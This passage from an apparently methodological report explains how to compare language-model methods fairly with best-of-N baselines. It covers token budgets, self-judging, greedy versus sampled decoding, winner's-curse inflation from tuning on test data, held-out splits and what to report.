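| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

With 1,000 tokens, selection is 8.5 points behind a single attempt, probably because each worker has too little room to reason. A single attempt hardly improves with more tokens, so dividing a larger allowance does less harm, and selection almost catches up. The change is clearest with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On FRAMES, its selection score rose from 43.0% with 1,000 tokens to 71.9% with 10,000, while its single-attempt score rose from 68.0% to 69.2%. Selection's slight lead at 10,000 tokens is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap.

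The systems had the same limit on thinking tokens, but a single attempt used far fewer than the systems with several workers. It would probably compare even better if all the systems used the same number. The limit did not count tokens in prompts or final answers.

Best-of-N on a reasoning model can look like a weak truthfulness baseline if the experimenter splits one token budget across the N candidates, leaving each too few tokens to reason with. Giving each candidate the full budget would fix that but use N times as many tokens, so it helps to report results for both setups.

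A debate can also lose correct answers that the models had already found. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), debate between copies of a small Qwen3 reasoning model reached 90% accuracy on one benchmark, while a single copy reached 85%, but the debate used 14.6 times as many tokens. A perfect judge choosing among the copies' answers would have scored 93% before the debate and 91% after it.

### Comparing with a whole curve

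A baseline with one fixed N rarely uses exactly as many tokens as the method under test. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, solved this by measuring accuracy at many values of N. He drew 16 answers per question from small Qwen2.5 models on two sets of mathematics problems, then repeatedly took random groups of N answers and recorded how often the majority was right and how many tokens the group used. This gave a curve of accuracy against tokens, and he compared each of seven methods with the curve at the number of tokens that method used.

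No method reliably beat the curve in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method was reliably below it. These counts include a correction for testing several methods at once, because with enough comparisons some will look significant by chance. Only two of the ten remained significant under a stricter correction across all 36.

One of the seven methods was best-of-8 with the model as its own judge. Mirzaei compared the model's choice with a majority vote over the same eight answers:

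| Model and test | Model's choice | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| 1.5 billion, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3 billion, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% |
| 3 billion, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7 billion, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% |
| 7 billion, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% |

For the 3-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, selection was less accurate than a single greedy answer, which was right 61.3% of the time. The smallest model picked the first candidate on the list about three-quarters of the time. At 7 billion parameters, the difference between selection and voting was too small to distinguish from zero. An untrained small model is therefore a poor judge for a best-of-N baseline, and a method may beat such a baseline only because the judge selects poorly.

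Selection looks even worse when the token count includes the text the judge reads. Because the judge has to read eight full solutions, best-of-8 used 1.25 to 1.42 input tokens for every token it generated, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for voting. For the smallest model on GSM8K, best-of-8 was 7.7 points below the curve when Mirzaei counted only generated tokens, and 9.1 points below when he counted input tokens as well.

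The actual budget can also differ from the planned one. Reflexion, another of the seven methods, prompts the model to check its answer and tries again only if the model marks it incorrect. The smallest model rated every answer correct, so Reflexion never made a second attempt. A reader who assumed it used its full budget of ten calls would misread the result.

### One greedy answer or one sampled answer

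In steering and fine-tuning papers, the base model's answers often come from greedy decoding, while best-of-N needs random sampling. Switching to sampling can change the base model's score before any selection takes place.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, compared greedy decoding with the average of 16 to 128 sampled runs at temperature 1. Greedy decoding scored higher on most tests, sometimes by a lot. For example, Qwen2-7B solved 83.5% of GSM8K problems with greedy decoding and 72.0% with sampling. The decoding method could also change how models ranked. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, Qwen2-7B was about level with Llama 3 8B under greedy decoding (23.7% vs. 23.5%) but behind it under sampling (16.1% vs. 18.4%).

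They also used two reward models to select among answers from Llama 3 8B. The table gives the average of the two results, because reporting only the better one would mean choosing a reward model by its test score. The last two columns are this report's own calculations.

| Test (N) | Greedy | One sample | Best-of-N | Gain over greedy | Gain over one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, programming (128) | 58.5 | 31.8 | 61.3 | 2.8 | 29.5 |
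| GSM8K, mathematics (128) | 67.6 | 64.4 | 85.0 | 17.4 | 20.6 |
| MMLU-Redux, knowledge (32) | 47.8 | 50.7 | 63.5 | 15.7 | 12.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2, open requests (16) | 26.8 | 29.2 | 30.6 | 3.8 | 1.4 |

On HumanEval, the gain from selection is ten times as large when measured against one sample as against greedy decoding. A single sample at temperature 1 scores 26.7 points lower than greedy decoding, and most of the gain over one sample only makes up for that loss. Users will care about the gain over greedy decoding, because that is the answer they would otherwise get. The gain over one sample shows what the judge contributes. Reporting both takes little extra work, since the average score of one sample comes from the same batch as the best-of-N results.

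Song and colleagues did not test TruthfulQA, where greedy decoding could be better or worse than random sampling. Suppose each question has one true and one false answer. Greedy decoding always gives the more likely one. If the true answer has a probability of 80% on half the questions and 30% on the rest, greedy decoding is right 50% of the time and a random sample 55%. If the probabilities are 90% and 0%, greedy decoding is still right 50% of the time, but a random sample only 45%. On questions where a misconception is the most likely answer but not the only one, switching to random sampling raises truthfulness without any judge. A steering method that only made the output more random could get the same benefit.

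### Choosing the best setting on the test

Researchers testing a steering method may try many strengths, layers and prompts. If they then report the setting with the highest test score, they too have selected the best of N, using the test labels to choose. Choosing the best checkpoint (a saved stage of training) or random seed by test score has the same effect. Researchers seldom count this selection in a method's budget.

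Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings on a test with 817 questions, and each setting has a true score of 50%. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 817), or 1.75 points. If the errors are independent, the highest score will by chance be on average 1.87 standard errors, or about 3.3 points, above the true score. The average overestimate is 2.0 points with five settings and 4.4 with 100. With 20 settings and only 40 questions, it is about 15 points.

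The errors are usually not independent, because every setting answers the same questions. An unusually easy set of questions raises all the scores together, which has no influence on which setting wins. If the errors of any two settings have a correlation of ρ, the expected inflation is

1.87 × 1.75 × √(1 − ρ)

The inflation is 1.6 points at ρ = 0.75 and 1.0 at ρ = 0.9. The correlation should be high between two nearly equal steering strengths, because they will give mostly the same answers, and it will probably be lower between two unrelated prompts. Real differences between the settings also reduce the inflation, because a clearly worse setting has little chance of being selected by luck.

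Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the inflation on public leaderboards with a method that allows for correlated errors:

1. Draw a random subset of the tasks, with replacement, and rank all the models on it.
2. Take the model that comes first and subtract its score on the full test from its score on the subset.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and average the differences.
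4. Multiply by √(m/N), where m is the number of tasks drawn and N is the full number, because scores on fewer tasks are noisier.

On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks, the top two of 173 models each scored 79.2%, with an estimated inflation of 0.9 points. The inflation would have been about 5 points if all 173 models had been equally good and their errors independent. Still, 0.9 points is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. A researcher could apply the same method to a table of steering settings if the table includes every setting tried and its result on each question.

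Selection can also happen before results are published. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some companies could privately test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and publish only the best one's score. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, that corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons with an equally good model.

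### Keeping the test questions separate

A held-out set removes this bias. The researcher chooses the setting on one group of questions and reports its score on another. Luck on the first group does not carry over to the second, so the reported score is right on average, however many settings the researcher tried. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) used a separate set of 600 items to check gains measured on selection sets of 8 to 256 items. The gains shrank on that set by about as much as a simple model of random noise predicts.

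Testing on only half of TruthfulQA raises the standard error from 1.75 to 2.5 points. Researchers can recover most of the lost precision by swapping the halves, choosing a setting again and averaging the two results. Because the two halves may favour different settings, the average describes the procedure of tuning and testing rather than any one setting.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, develop this idea for prompt tuning. They repeatedly split a fresh set of questions, use one part to assign weights to a fixed list of candidate prompts or programs, and score them on the other. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, they found that reporting the winner's score could change the conclusion about whether a tuned system was better than the default one. In their main experiments, however, a candidate that scores 60% gets only about 5%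 more weight than one that scores 55%, so the result is close to the list's average score and may understate what a user who picked the winner would get.

Testing on held-out questions keeps tuning from inflating the scores, but it doesn't correct for tuning one method more than the other. Trying 20 steering strengths can find a setting that really is better, while a baseline run with only one temperature, one N and one judge prompt can't improve in this way. Both methods should get the same number of trials on the tuning questions. WebGPT reports a case where tuning the baseline removed much of reinforcement learning's apparent lead.

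### What to report

Confidence intervals should treat the question as the unit. Answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so 64 answers to each of 817 questions are not 52,288 independent observations. A simple solution is to resample whole questions, with all their answers, and recalculate the scores each time. Keeping both methods' results on each question together also makes the comparison more precise. With the 20% disagreement assumed earlier, the margin of error over all 817 questions is about 3 points, versus nearly 5 if the researcher treats the two scores as unrelated.

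These intervals do not cover the variation between runs. In tests by Song and colleagues, the best of 128 sampled runs of Qwen2-7B beat the worst by 27 points on HumanEval's 164 problems. Repeating the experiment with new seeds and reporting the average over all seeds accounts for this variation.

A report that compares a method with best-of-N should therefore include:

- **Scores against N:** the best-of-N score and pass@N at several values of N, with the tokens and judge calls used at each. The base model's greedy score and its average score for one sample belong on the same graph.
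- **Both judges:** which model, probe or person selected the answers and which one scored them, with error rates measured on the selected answers. If one judge did both jobs, the score is inflated, as explained earlier.
- **Labels used:** how many truth labels each method needed for training, for fitting a steering vector or judge, and for tuning.
- **Settings tried:** every strength, prompt, temperature, checkpoint and seed, for the baseline as well as the method, and which questions decided the winner.
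- **Intervals over questions:** a confidence interval for each score and for the difference between the methods, with a correction if the report tests several methods.
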